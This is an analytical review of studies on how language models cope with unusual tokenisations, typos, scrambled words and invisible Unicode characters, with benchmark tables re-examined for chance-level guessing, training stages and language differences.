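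The 62.0% retention figure for OLMo-2 is too high because it isn't corrected for guessing. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most natural of four continuations, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 28.2% with character tokens. That is 41% retention, but guessing alone gives 25% accuracy, so the model lost 93% of its above-chance accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but retention was still 68%.

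Correcting the published scores for guessing changes the results on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The figures below are the average shares of above-chance accuracy that remain, excluding Winogrande, where Qwen never scored above chance.

| Model | Random | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 56% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 47% | 21% |

Qwen handles the unfamiliar tokens well, and much of its loss comes from one benchmark that tests what pronouns refer to. Llama keeps more than half of its ability. OLMo-2 loses most of its ability when given character tokens, so the common summary that instruction-tuned models are robust to non-canonical tokenisation is true of only some models.

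### Tasks that become easier

Zheng and colleagues also built four tasks on which different tokens might help Llama-3.1-8B. Three used character tokens. The fourth, adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers, grouped the digits differently.

| Task | Canonical tokens | Alternative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Writing words that spell out an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
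| Choosing the right description of a program | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Ten-digit arithmetic | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Llama's tokeniser cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Here the first group stands for 849 ten-millions, but its place value would change with the length of the number. Cutting from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, the billions, millions, thousands and units that people separate with commas. Cutting numbers this way nearly doubled the model's accuracy with no further training. The model has had the most training on the canonical tokenisation, but that tokenisation represents the text poorly for some tasks.

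The case for character tokens is weaker. Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where they expected a benefit and tried only one model. Their 20 benchmarks included CUTE, an existing one on rearranging letters and words. Llama's accuracy on it fell from 68.0% to 52.7% with character tokens, so direct access to the letters evidently doesn't help with every question about letters.

### The effect of instruction tuning

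Base models seem to fail the same test completely. Zheng and colleagues gave requests in character tokens to the base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama and to versions from each later stage of training, then measured the share of words in each reply that were among the 10,000 most common English words. The base models scored 0.317 at best. Given a request about cooking for visitors, one base model wrote phrases such as "haviin gauests at your hoome" and then began to repeat itself. Much of the improvement in later versions came with supervised fine-tuning, when a base model first trains on pairs of requests and responses.

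To find out which part of that stage mattered, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter base Llama model several times, changing one feature each time. With standard fine-tuning, the model scored 0.786 for spelling on character tokens. Developers normally train the model to predict only the response, but training it to predict the request as well did no harm. Neither did replacing the chat format's special markers with the plain words "Question" and "Answer".

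Two other changes removed the benefit. The score was 0.070 when the request and response ran together with no template, and 0.181 when the researchers kept the template but replaced each request with an equally long stretch from the start of the response. The benefit therefore depends on both pairing real requests with real responses and putting a marker between them. The base models in the first test also received "Question" and "Answer" labels, so the marker alone does nothing for an untrained model. All these comparisons come from one small model and one set of training data.

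To explain the results, Zheng and colleagues propose that both base and instruction-tuned models work out what the text means but treat the odd tokens as misspellings. The base model then continues the apparent misspellings, while the instruction-tuned model answers fluently anyway.

They ran two tests of this idea on Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the model had to repeat a word given in character tokens, correcting any typos. The base model got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the other, the model saw a correctly spelled word in character tokens next to a misspelled word in canonical tokens and had to say which was misspelled. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

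The repetition test is good evidence that the base model can recover the word, although repeating a word requires only its spelling, not its meaning. The misspelling test is harder to interpret. A score near 50% could mean that the model cannot tell an odd tokenisation from a typo, or that it cannot do the task at all. Zheng and colleagues don't report the models' scores when both words are in canonical tokens, which would help distinguish these explanations.

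A different stress test suggests that instruction tuning helps more generally, though not always. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) blocks the tokens a model prefers as it writes, and measures what share of its previously correct answers stay correct. In the mildest version of the test on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B kept 8% of its correct answers as a base model and 48% after instruction tuning. The figures were 15% and 45% for OLMo-2-7B, and 25% and 90% for Gemma-3-12B. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no difference (14% and 16%), and on trivia questions the difference was small in every family. The test disrupts the model's own output, not the prompt, so the result is only an analogy. It fits the idea that instruction tuning teaches models to get back to a sensible answer rather than to understand more.

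### Across the stages of training

If a base model already understands retokenised text, the ability should appear during pre-training. Jain and colleagues tested this in OLMo-2-7B without having it generate text. They gave the model a passage in non-canonical tokens, followed by the same passage in canonical ones, and a statement that the two were identical. They then measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct next token, so lower surprisal means a better prediction.

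With no earlier copy, the average loss was about 2.5 nats per token, or a typical probability of 8% for the right token. After a retokenised copy, it fell to about 0.06 nats, or 94%. The model could therefore match almost every word to its unfamiliar version. Across versions of the model saved during pre-training, the benefit of the earlier copy grew steadily, long before any instruction tuning. Retokenising a prompt also shifts the model's internal states less and less as training goes on, except in the last layer, where the average shift grows.

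Jain and colleagues call this partial insensitivity to segmentation "retokenization symmetry". They also tracked it over the course of training using HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. The failure rate on retokenised prompts fell in two steps, first early in pre-training and then with supervised fine-tuning. The failure rate on canonical prompts fell at the same two points and was always lower. Much of the apparent gain in robustness at the fine-tuning stage may therefore be an improvement in programming ability.

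This changes how to read Zheng and colleagues' claim that robustness arises during instruction tuning. They measured the quality of replies, which instruction tuning improves dramatically. The comprehension behind those replies develops earlier and, as far as anyone has measured, gradually.

On HumanEval, OLMo-2-7B solved more problems from prompts with typos than from retokenised prompts, even though the retokenised prompts had every letter correct and only the segmentation was unusual. The comparison isn't quite even, because the typos were confined to the English description in each problem and the retokenised prompts were longer. But it does show that a change isn't necessarily mild for the model just because it leaves the text intact.

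When Jain and colleagues tried many segmentations of each prompt, the model also solved a few problems that it had failed in repeated attempts with canonical tokens. Changing the segmentation can lead the model to write a different program, which is occasionally correct.

### Twenty-seven languages

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment beyond English, testing three instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks in 27 languages. They drew at random from all tokenisations of the text, so a new token could also cross the boundary between two canonical tokens. The table gives the average relative drop.

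| Model | Random | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, the only model both studies tested, had an average loss under random tokenisation of 12.3% on the English benchmarks and nearly twice that here. The studies also used different benchmarks and sampling, so language may not explain all of the gap. But Ghosh and Jyothi still found large differences between languages on a single benchmark, ARC's school science questions. As the tokens got shorter, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all its accuracy in English but lost much more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

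They attribute the pattern to fragmentation, the number of tokens per word. Their main statistical test predicts whether a model answers a retokenised ARC question correctly, given whether it answered the original correctly and how fragmented the original was. In English, each additional token per word cut the odds of a correct answer by about two thirds. The effect was similar in Chinese, but in Basque and Italian the odds fell by only about 14%.

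This test compares questions within one language, so it cannot show why models do worse in one language than in another. Performance in Basque was poor overall but had one of the weakest links to fragmentation. Languages that tokenisers split into many tokens also tend to be scarce in the training data, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate these influences. A model might do worse in Basque because it saw less Basque in training, regardless of the number of tokens.

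The link to fragmentation also cannot hold for the most fragmented text, because there are very few other ways to cut it. Qwen's tokeniser already cuts Gujarati, Bengali, Tamil and several other languages almost into single characters. An average Gujarati sentence has about 13 possible tokenisations in Qwen's vocabulary and about 10⁶⁰ in Gemma's. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore left these languages out of their main results and tested them separately. In Gujarati, Qwen's accuracy fell by less than two points and Gemma's by about four. In Bengali, Qwen's fell by five points and Gemma's by twelve. A small loss can therefore mean that the experiment barely changed the tokenisation.

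To check whether longer prompts explain the losses, they also ran a test using only tokenisations within 5% of the canonical length. On ARC, accuracy still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. For most languages the loss was one to four points, and in English, French and Chinese accuracy hardly changed. So in some languages, where the text is split affects accuracy even when the length is nearly the same. This test doesn't show how much length contributes to the larger losses from very fine tokens.

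Larger models did somewhat better. On questions about a passage, the drop shrank from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version. On maths problems, it shrank from 21.1% to 16.2%. The smallest model's score on multiple-choice questions rose by 27% under random tokenisation, but this isn't evidence of a benefit, because the model had failed to follow the answer format and scored 26% with canonical tokens, about the level of guessing.

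### Short answers and multiple choice

The two studies differ on which type of question shows the larger drop in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that models retain more of their accuracy when they write an answer than when they pick an option. They suggest this is because a model writing a longer answer soon has its own canonical tokens to build on, whereas a multiple-choice answer ends after one letter. Ghosh and Jyothi, however, report larger drops on the two short-answer benchmarks than on the four multiple-choice ones.

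Guessing explains much of the conflict. All four multiple-choice benchmarks have four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%, while the short-answer benchmarks have no such baseline. After correcting for guessing, the published averages for random tokenisation are roughly as follows.

| Model | Drop, short-answer | Drop, multiple-choice, as reported | Drop, multiple-choice, corrected |
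|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11% | 9% | 14% |

After the correction, Llama and Gemma lose more on multiple-choice questions, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues, while Qwen loses about the same on both. The correction also widens the gap that Zheng and colleagues found in English, because their multiple-choice scores had the same floor and were still lower.

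The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ghosh and Jyothi use only two short-answer tests, and Qwen's large drop comes mostly from one of them, a multilingual set of maths problems. Its accuracy on that test with canonical tokens is about 45% at every model size from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Mathematical ability normally improves with size, so something else, such as the way the scoring program extracts the answer, may be holding the score down. The nine short-answer tests in the English study include two where Qwen and Llama lost almost nothing, and one that measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to the reply it gave with canonical tokens. Equally good replies would score 50% on that test, so retention there means something different from retention of accuracy.

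How the answer is collected also makes a difference. Steger and colleagues compared the probabilities that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave to the full text of each option, after ten solved examples in canonical tokens. Splitting the question into up to four times as many tokens lowered accuracy on the easier ARC questions only from 78.2% to 73.8%. Zheng and colleagues had their Llama model write the letter of its answer, with no examples, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 69.8% with character tokens. The models and prompts differ in several ways, but the contrast makes it unlikely that multiple-choice questions are inherently sensitive to changes in tokenization. Part of the larger drop probably comes from having to follow an instruction to reply with a single letter.

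Some of the damage does not depend on the form of the answer. Ghosh and Jyothi also took each model's internal state at the end of a sentence and looked for the most similar state among sentences in another language. In all three models, the nearest sentence was the correct translation more often with canonical tokens than with random or character tokens. Accuracy fell most for Thai. The models did not have to write an answer or choose an option in this test, so retokenisation must also change how they represent the sentence.

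### How unseen the sequences are

Models can read non-canonical token sequences, although they would hardly ever generate them. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical tokenisation of a text is in practice the most likely one, and that its probability is very close to the total for all tokenisations of that text.

*Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a research agenda, argues that ordinary training text gives models constant practice in assembling words from fragments. Tokenisers split rare words, names, inflected forms and variable names in code into several tokens, along with some common words. Zheng and colleagues give the example of GPT-2's tokeniser, which keeps *dictionary* whole but splits *dictionaries* into *diction* and *aries*. A model that treats the two as related has to learn something about how tokens are spelled. Typos also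 break familiar words into small canonical pieces, which may be why an odd segmentation resembles a misspelling to the model. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) looks for the internal process that reassembles the words.

Retokenisation thus tests new combinations of familiar tokens. Good results show that a model can process token sequences it has not seen in training, but they are no reason to expect it to handle Hebrew vowel signs or a rare script, where it may have seen little of the tokens themselves. The losses outside English fit this interpretation, since a model has seen fewer examples of both the words and their fragments in a language that is scarce in its training data.

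A few non-canonical sequences do get into training. Zheng and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V3 deliberately split some tokens that combine several punctuation marks. Models can also produce such sequences during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from its own answers. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) counted how often this happens in four models. The rate was highest for a small Qwen model on maths problems, where 5.2% of answers contained at least one non-canonical stretch. In most other settings the share was below 0.4%, and the affected tokens never exceeded 0.08% of the total. Models that have been through reinforcement learning may therefore have seen a few sequences of the kind that experimenters treat as unseen. This exposure cannot explain why a base Llama model repeats retokenised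 words correctly, because its training stopped before any reinforcement learning.

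## Experiments that change the text: typos, scrambling, extra characters

Users cannot feed a model retokenised text, but they often change the text itself. They hit the wrong key, leave out capital letters or paste in invisible characters. These changes vary widely in how often they appear on the web. If models can read only the kinds of text they were trained on, the rarer changes should do more damage.

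### Simulating a typist

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages. They wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates a person at a physical keyboard and makes four kinds of error:

- replacing a letter with its neighbour on the same row of keys (*ideas* becomes *ideaa*)
- inserting an extra letter after a correct one (*green* becomes *greenm*)
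- deleting a letter (*Colorless* becomes *Coorless*)
- swapping two adjacent letters, but only if different hands type them (*furiously* becomes *furioulsy*)

A typo rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words. The program picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. It never changes the first letter, because typists rarely get that wrong, and it makes insertions about half as often as each of the other errors. It also leaves digits and number words alone, since a typo there could change the maths problem.

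To check whether MulTypo's errors look real, Zhao and colleagues showed people 30 sentences, half with MulTypo's errors and half with random errors that weren't based on keyboard layout. English readers judged 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural on average, compared with about 5 of the 15 others. The difference was significant in 11 of the 12 languages. In Arabic, the random errors scored slightly higher.

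### One typo in ten words

The models were Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, each in three sizes. They answered reading-comprehension and exam questions, solved grade-school maths problems, translated sentences, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Every prompt included three worked examples. The typos were in the examples and questions, not the instructions. The table gives the average relative drop in performance for the instruction-tuned models at a typo rate of 10%.

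| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less in two of the families, but Qwen3 showed no such trend. Point losses probably understate the benefit of size, because a small model that scores near the guessing level has few points to lose. The smallest Gemma model averaged only about 24 points on clean text, while a model that guessed on the three multiple-choice tasks and scored zero on the other two would average about 17. The smallest Gemma model lost 2.4 points, roughly a third of its margin over that baseline. The largest lost a similar number of points, but this was only about 5% of its margin.

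The drops also vary by language. A negative figure means that accuracy rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

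Zhao and colleagues conclude that English is consistently among the most robust languages and that the Latin script helps. The figures support this for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost more in English than in French, German, Russian or Arabic. Gemma improved slightly in English, which also suggests that differences of two or three per cent may be noise.

The languages did not all have the same tests, either. The Greek average leaves out maths and exam questions. The Bengali average includes both but leaves out judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that typos at this rate barely affected. Part of the contrast between Greek and Bengali could therefore come from the tasks. Translation is a cleaner comparison because every language was tested in both directions. Typos in the source sentence did less harm to translations from English than to translations into English, especially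 for languages such as Armenian and Georgian. Ghosh and Jyothi's results for odd tokenisations also tended to be worse outside English.

### Maths problems

Zhao and colleagues infer that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. Qwen's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed at a typo rate of 10%. Its accuracy in maths fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%.

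However, the maths problems require a written number, whereas a model can guess on the classification tasks. Zhao and colleagues give exact scores for one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. The last column below adjusts the model's drops in score to account for guessing.

| Task | 10% typos | 70% typos | Relative drop | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
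| Does one sentence follow from another? (3 options) | 55.8% | 43.2% | 23% | 56% |
| Questions about a passage (4 options) | 76.6% | 61.9% | 19% | 29% |
| Exam questions (4 options) | 43.4% | 31.3% | 28% | 66% |
| Maths (written answer) | 53.8% | 38.8% | 28% | 28% |

After correcting for chance, maths no longer has the largest drop of the four tasks, and the classification task, which had seemed robust, loses more than half of its accuracy above chance. Maths does have the largest drop in the same experiment with random typos, where its accuracy fell by 74% between the two rates, compared with a corrected drop of 68% for judging sentence pairs.

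The maths answers also had a limit of 200 tokens. A model that needs more tokens to work through a garbled problem could run out before it reaches the answer, and this would count as a failure to reason.

Zhao and colleagues then tried much harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on the 60 problems from 2025 and 2026 in five languages. Accuracy generally fell as the typo rate rose, though less for the larger models. Heavy typos lowered accuracy more in Russian and Bengali than in English, French and German. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so this experiment is better evidence for the general decline than for any ranking of languages.

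### Realistic and random errors

The best test of whether rarity matters would vary how common the errors are while keeping their number fixed. Zhao and colleagues came close to this by comparing, on the same Gemma model, MulTypo's errors with random ones and with those in WikiTypos, a collection of real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history.

Across five tasks and three typo rates, accuracy was highest with MulTypo's errors in 12 of 15 comparisons. The biggest gap was in maths at a 70% typo rate, where the model got 38.8% right with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with Wikipedia ones and 12.0% with random ones. Qwen3-4B also did better with MulTypo's errors than with random ones. The difference was significant at every typo rate for maths and questions about a passage, but not at any rate for exam questions or judging sentence pairs.

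Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because such typos appear in their pre-training data. The Wikipedia errors fit this explanation poorly. They are real mistakes from a site that developers commonly train models on, yet they did less harm than random errors in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. Some replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which may explain the extra harm.

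MulTypo may have an advantage in maths for another reason, since it leaves number words and first letters unchanged. Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether the other two methods did the same. If a random typo makes a number unreadable, the problem can't be solved, however familiar the typo. The comparison is therefore consistent with an effect of rarity, but it doesn't rule out this other explanation.

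### Capital letters, punctuation and word order

Some users type everything in lower case and without punctuation. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested how this affects 41 open models with up to nine billion parameters. The models had to match each request to a voice assistant with one of 60 actions, such as setting an alarm. Ganesh and colleagues then altered 500 requests in four ways and reported the effects for the 28 models that had got more than 30% of the original requests right.

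Lowercasing did not change the accuracy of any of the 28 models. Removing punctuation changed accuracy by an average of 0.24 percentage points, and swapping adjacent words lowered it by an average of 2.2 points. Typos were by far the most harmful change, and their effect varied widely, as these four models show.

| Model | Accuracy on clean requests | Loss from typos (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
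| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 11% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 50% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean requests but lost nine times as many points as its successor when the requests contained typos. High accuracy on clean text therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to typos. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that all the figures come from a single set of random errors. Another set could change the smaller differences.

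The DeepSeek model's score may have dropped for a different reason. It is a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before it answers, and the test allowed only 20 tokens of output. A smaller model of the same kind scored zero on clean requests because its reasoning used up all 20. If typos make the larger model reason more often or at greater length, it would also run out of tokens before giving some of its correct answers.

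Lowercasing the requests produced exactly zero change in 28 models, which is suspicious. The requests come from *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench and colleagues, 2022), a dataset based on an earlier collection of spoken commands. Its example request, "what is the temperature in new york", has no capital letters, and neither does the raw English entry that *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023), a study of gender bias in language data, reproduces from the dataset. If all the requests were already in lower case, lowercasing left the prompts identical, and the models would have given identical answers because they always chose their most probable next token. Transcribed commands may also contain little punctuation to remove. The study is good evidence that typos matter, but it probably doesn't show whether capital letters do.

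### Scrambled words

Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, compared the effects of scrambling and typos on models from the Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 families. To scramble the text, they shuffled short runs of letters within words. To simulate typos, they added, deleted and replaced characters. The typos did more harm on all four benchmarks, even though they were applied with a probability of 30%, compared with 50% for the shuffling. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed high when letters were shuffled, but typos lowered it, as they did for every other model.

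The idea that models can read scrambled text dates from GPT-4's first months. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, and asked models to restore them. Even when every letter of every word was scrambled, GPT-4 cut the edit distance to the original (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other) by 95%. Other models did much worse unless each word's first and last letters stayed in place.

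Restoring a sentence is an unusual request, so Cao and colleagues also asked ordinary questions about scrambled news. A model can get some of these right by guessing or from what it already knows. To allow for this, they measured accuracy a third time after replacing the letters with random ones, which left nothing to read. They then calculated how much of the benefit of reading survived:

retained benefit = (scrambled − random letters) / (original − random letters)

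This formula accounts for chance, prior knowledge and implausible options, while a fixed correction accounts only for chance. GPT-4 retained 87.8% of the benefit with every word scrambled.

Scrambling the question in algebra problems lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, but it lowered the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%. In a separate test on dialogues, arithmetic questions tended to be affected more than other kinds, even for GPT-4. This fits the idea that maths is especially vulnerable, though the effect on GPT-4, the strongest model, was again small.

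Models probably rely heavily on context to recognise scrambled words. When Chai and colleagues gave Llama 3 models scrambled words on their own, both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions did poorly on words of more than 12 letters. In a sentence, the neighbouring words limit what a scrambled word can be. If those words are scrambled too, the model has to work them all out together.

### Three ways to damage the same problem

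*Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of common and rare changes. It altered the text of maths problems from GSM8K in three ways. The model must write out each answer as a number, so it can rarely get one right by guessing.

The first method makes four errors in each chosen word: it deletes one letter, replaces another, swaps two adjacent letters and inserts a random one. The second shuffles all the letters of each chosen word. The third inserts an invisible character after every visible one and after every space. These invisible characters are variation selectors, which Unicode provides for choosing how the preceding character looks. The prompt looks normal on a screen, but *the* reaches the model as *t*, *h* and *e*, each followed by an invisible character.

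| Model | Clean | 30% of words mistyped | All words mistyped | All words shuffled | One invisible character per letter | Three per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 74.8% | 16.0% | 90.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 69.0% | 11.9% | 82.6% | 82.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 68.4% | 6.6% | 58.0% | 79.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 61.6% | 2.7% | 38.4% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
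| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 62.5% | 6.9% | 35.8% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

How rare a type of text is doesn't predict these results well. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of the problems when every word was shuffled, even though such text hardly exists on the web. It solved 74.8% when only 30% of the words had typos. Those typos were much denser than real ones, with four in each affected word, but many of the surrounding words were intact.

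The information a change destroys is a good guide to how much it will reduce accuracy. A shuffled word still has all its letters, and context can often settle their order, but a mistyped word may have lost the letters that distinguished it from other words. If *two* loses its middle letter and then has another replaced, no reader could be sure of recovering it, and it may be essential to a maths problem. Zhuo and colleagues also applied each of the four errors separately. Deleting letters did the most harm and inserting them the least, as one would expect if lost information is the main problem. Even with one error in every word, accuracy fell by no more than 40%, whereas the four errors together reduced it to almost zero.

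Invisible characters remove no information, however, so lost information cannot explain why they lower Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 93.6% to 10.0%. A person would not notice them. Llama-3.1-70B handles mistyped words about as well as Qwen3-30B does, so robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to another.

### Separating noise from fragmentation

Invisible characters prevent the tokeniser from joining letters into words, so the model receives single letters mixed with noise. To measure the harm from single letters alone, Zhuo and colleagues gave two models clean problems with every character as its own token. Qwen3-30B, without its thinking mode, solved 91.4% of them, compared with 94.1% with normal tokens, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 88.3% instead of 93.6%. Splitting each word at a random place lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in both models.

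For these large models, fragmentation alone does little harm, and most of the loss comes from the added characters. Small models are more sensitive to fragmentation. The accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0% when clean text was split into character tokens.

The added characters greatly lengthen the prompt. UTF-8 stores each variation selector in three or four bytes, so three of them after every letter add between 9 and 12 bytes to a letter that takes up one. The model has probably met most of these bytes often in other characters but hardly ever in long random runs between the letters of English words. Zhuo and colleagues found two signs that the amount and variety of noise matter:

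- Inserting the same invisible character every time did much less harm than choosing at random from all 256 variation selectors.
- Adding an irrelevant story to the start of each problem did no harm on clean text. With one invisible character after each letter, the longest story cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 43.4% to 5.2%.

Zhuo and colleagues also tried a visible character, the letter *A*. Adding one *A* after each character reduced accuracy to 3.2%, lower than adding two. The tokeniser often joined a single *A* to a neighbouring letter, putting noise and text in the same token. When they forced every character into its own token, the anomaly disappeared. Segmentation therefore matters a great deal when it mixes noise with text, even though a large model handles oddly segmented clean text well.

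Larger models do not always handle altered text better. Larger Qwen3 models read shuffled words better, but with one invisible character per letter, the 14-billion-parameter version solved 11.7% of the problems, fewer than the 8-billion (18.8%) and 4-billion (15.1%) versions. The 32-billion version solved 53.6%.

Reasoning before the answer usually helped with invisible characters. With three of them per letter, DeepSeek-Reasoner solved more than twice as many problems as DeepSeek-Chat, and thinking mode raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 19.9% to 36.6%. But with every word shuffled, thinking mode lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 71.6% to 58.0%.

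Comparisons between model families need some caution, because the instructions around the problem were in Chinese for DeepSeek and Qwen and in English for Llama. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and today's strongest models may tolerate more noise than any of them. GPT-4's near-perfect reading of scrambled text seemed exceptional in 2023, but an open model did something similar two years later.

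### Does instruction tuning help?

Zhao and colleagues also compared each instruction-tuned model with its base model. The tuned models were more accurate, but typos often lowered their accuracy by at least as many percentage points as they lowered the base models'. For example, the tuned Gemma models' accuracy on maths problems fell from about 48% on clean text to about 33% at a typo rate of 40%. This appears to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning enables a model to reply well to oddly tokenised requests.

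The two experiments measured different things. Zheng and colleagues scored the spelling of the replies, which improved because tuned models answered a strange request instead of continuing it. Zhao and colleagues scored whether answers were correct. Their worked examples showed the base models what an answer looks like, so these models were unlikely to continue a request instead of answering it, which is the fault that instruction tuning repairs. Adding more examples, however, did not make any model more robust.

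The inputs also differed in how much of the original text a model could recover. Oddly tokenised text keeps every letter, and Zheng and colleagues' base Llama model could repeat the words almost as accurately as the tuned one. A typo can remove or replace a letter. Learning to respond to requests gives a model no obvious new way to work out the original letter, so there is little reason to expect it to reduce the loss from typos.

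The conclusion that tuning does not improve robustness also depends on measuring losses in percentage points. Suppose a base model falls from 30% to 20% and its tuned version from 48% to 38%. Both lose ten points, but the relative drop is 33% for the base model and 21% for the tuned one. Measured by relative drop, tuning may help somewhat even when both models lose the same number of points.

Instruction-tuned models can still differ widely in how much typos affect them. Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came from the same developer and had about the same number of parameters, but in the voice-assistant test, typos lowered one model's score by 11.7 points and the other's by 1.3.

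## Training experiments: the tokeniser and exposure to variation

Comparing finished models cannot show why one handles unusual text better than another. Llama and Qwen, for example, have different tokenisers, but they were also trained on different text for different lengths of time. To isolate a cause, researchers have to train the models themselves and change one thing at a time. Training is expensive, so most of the models in these experiments are small. Researchers have varied the tokeniser and the range of tokenisations used in training.

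### Fourteen tokenisers, one training recipe

For their TokSuite project, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each. All have the same architecture and were trained on documents from the same corpus in the same order. English made up 40% of the tokens, and Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi 15% each. Any token shared by two vocabularies started with the same embedding in both models. The team used existing tokenisers, from ByT5's byte-level tokeniser, with 259 tokens, to those of XGLM and Gemma-2, with about 256,000 each.

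The test starts from 40 easy questions with four options each, such as the capital of France or the number of legs a cow has. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and altered them in ways that real users might, for example by typing Turkish on an English keyboard. With extra questions on arithmetic and science, the test has nearly 5,000 items. Because these are base models, the option with the highest probability, adjusted for its length in bytes, counts as the model's answer.

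| Change to the question | Average relative drop | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode styling (English) | 53% | 11% (XGLM) | 61% (Comma, mBERT) |
| Optional diacritics (not English) | 44% | 33% (TokenMonster) | 55% (Llama-3.2) |
| Foreign keyboards and romanisation (not English) | 31% | 23% (TokenMonster) | 36% (Qwen-3) |
| Scientific notation and diagrams (English) | 28% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 43% (Tekken) |
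| LaTeX formulas (English) | 22% | 14% (mBERT) | 29% (XGLM) |
| Typos and other noise (not English) | 21% | 18% (three tokenisers) | 25% (Gemma-2, Aya) |
| Typos and other noise (English) | 15% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 19% (Aya) |
| Spelling and grammar errors (English) | 11% | 4% (ByT5) | 18% (Tekken) |

Unicode styling means writing the question in decorative characters, such as circled or double-struck letters. The models got 95% of the plain English questions right on average, so a model that only guessed would show a relative drop of 74%. A drop of 53% means the models lost roughly 70% of their accuracy above chance.

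The smaller drops are harder to interpret. The team kept questions that most of the models already answered correctly, so almost any rewording would tend to lower the scores. Paraphrases with no errors lowered them by 8% in English, 9% in Farsi, 11% in Turkish and 3% in Chinese. English spelling and grammar errors lowered them by 11%, which is not much more than the 8% for English paraphrases.

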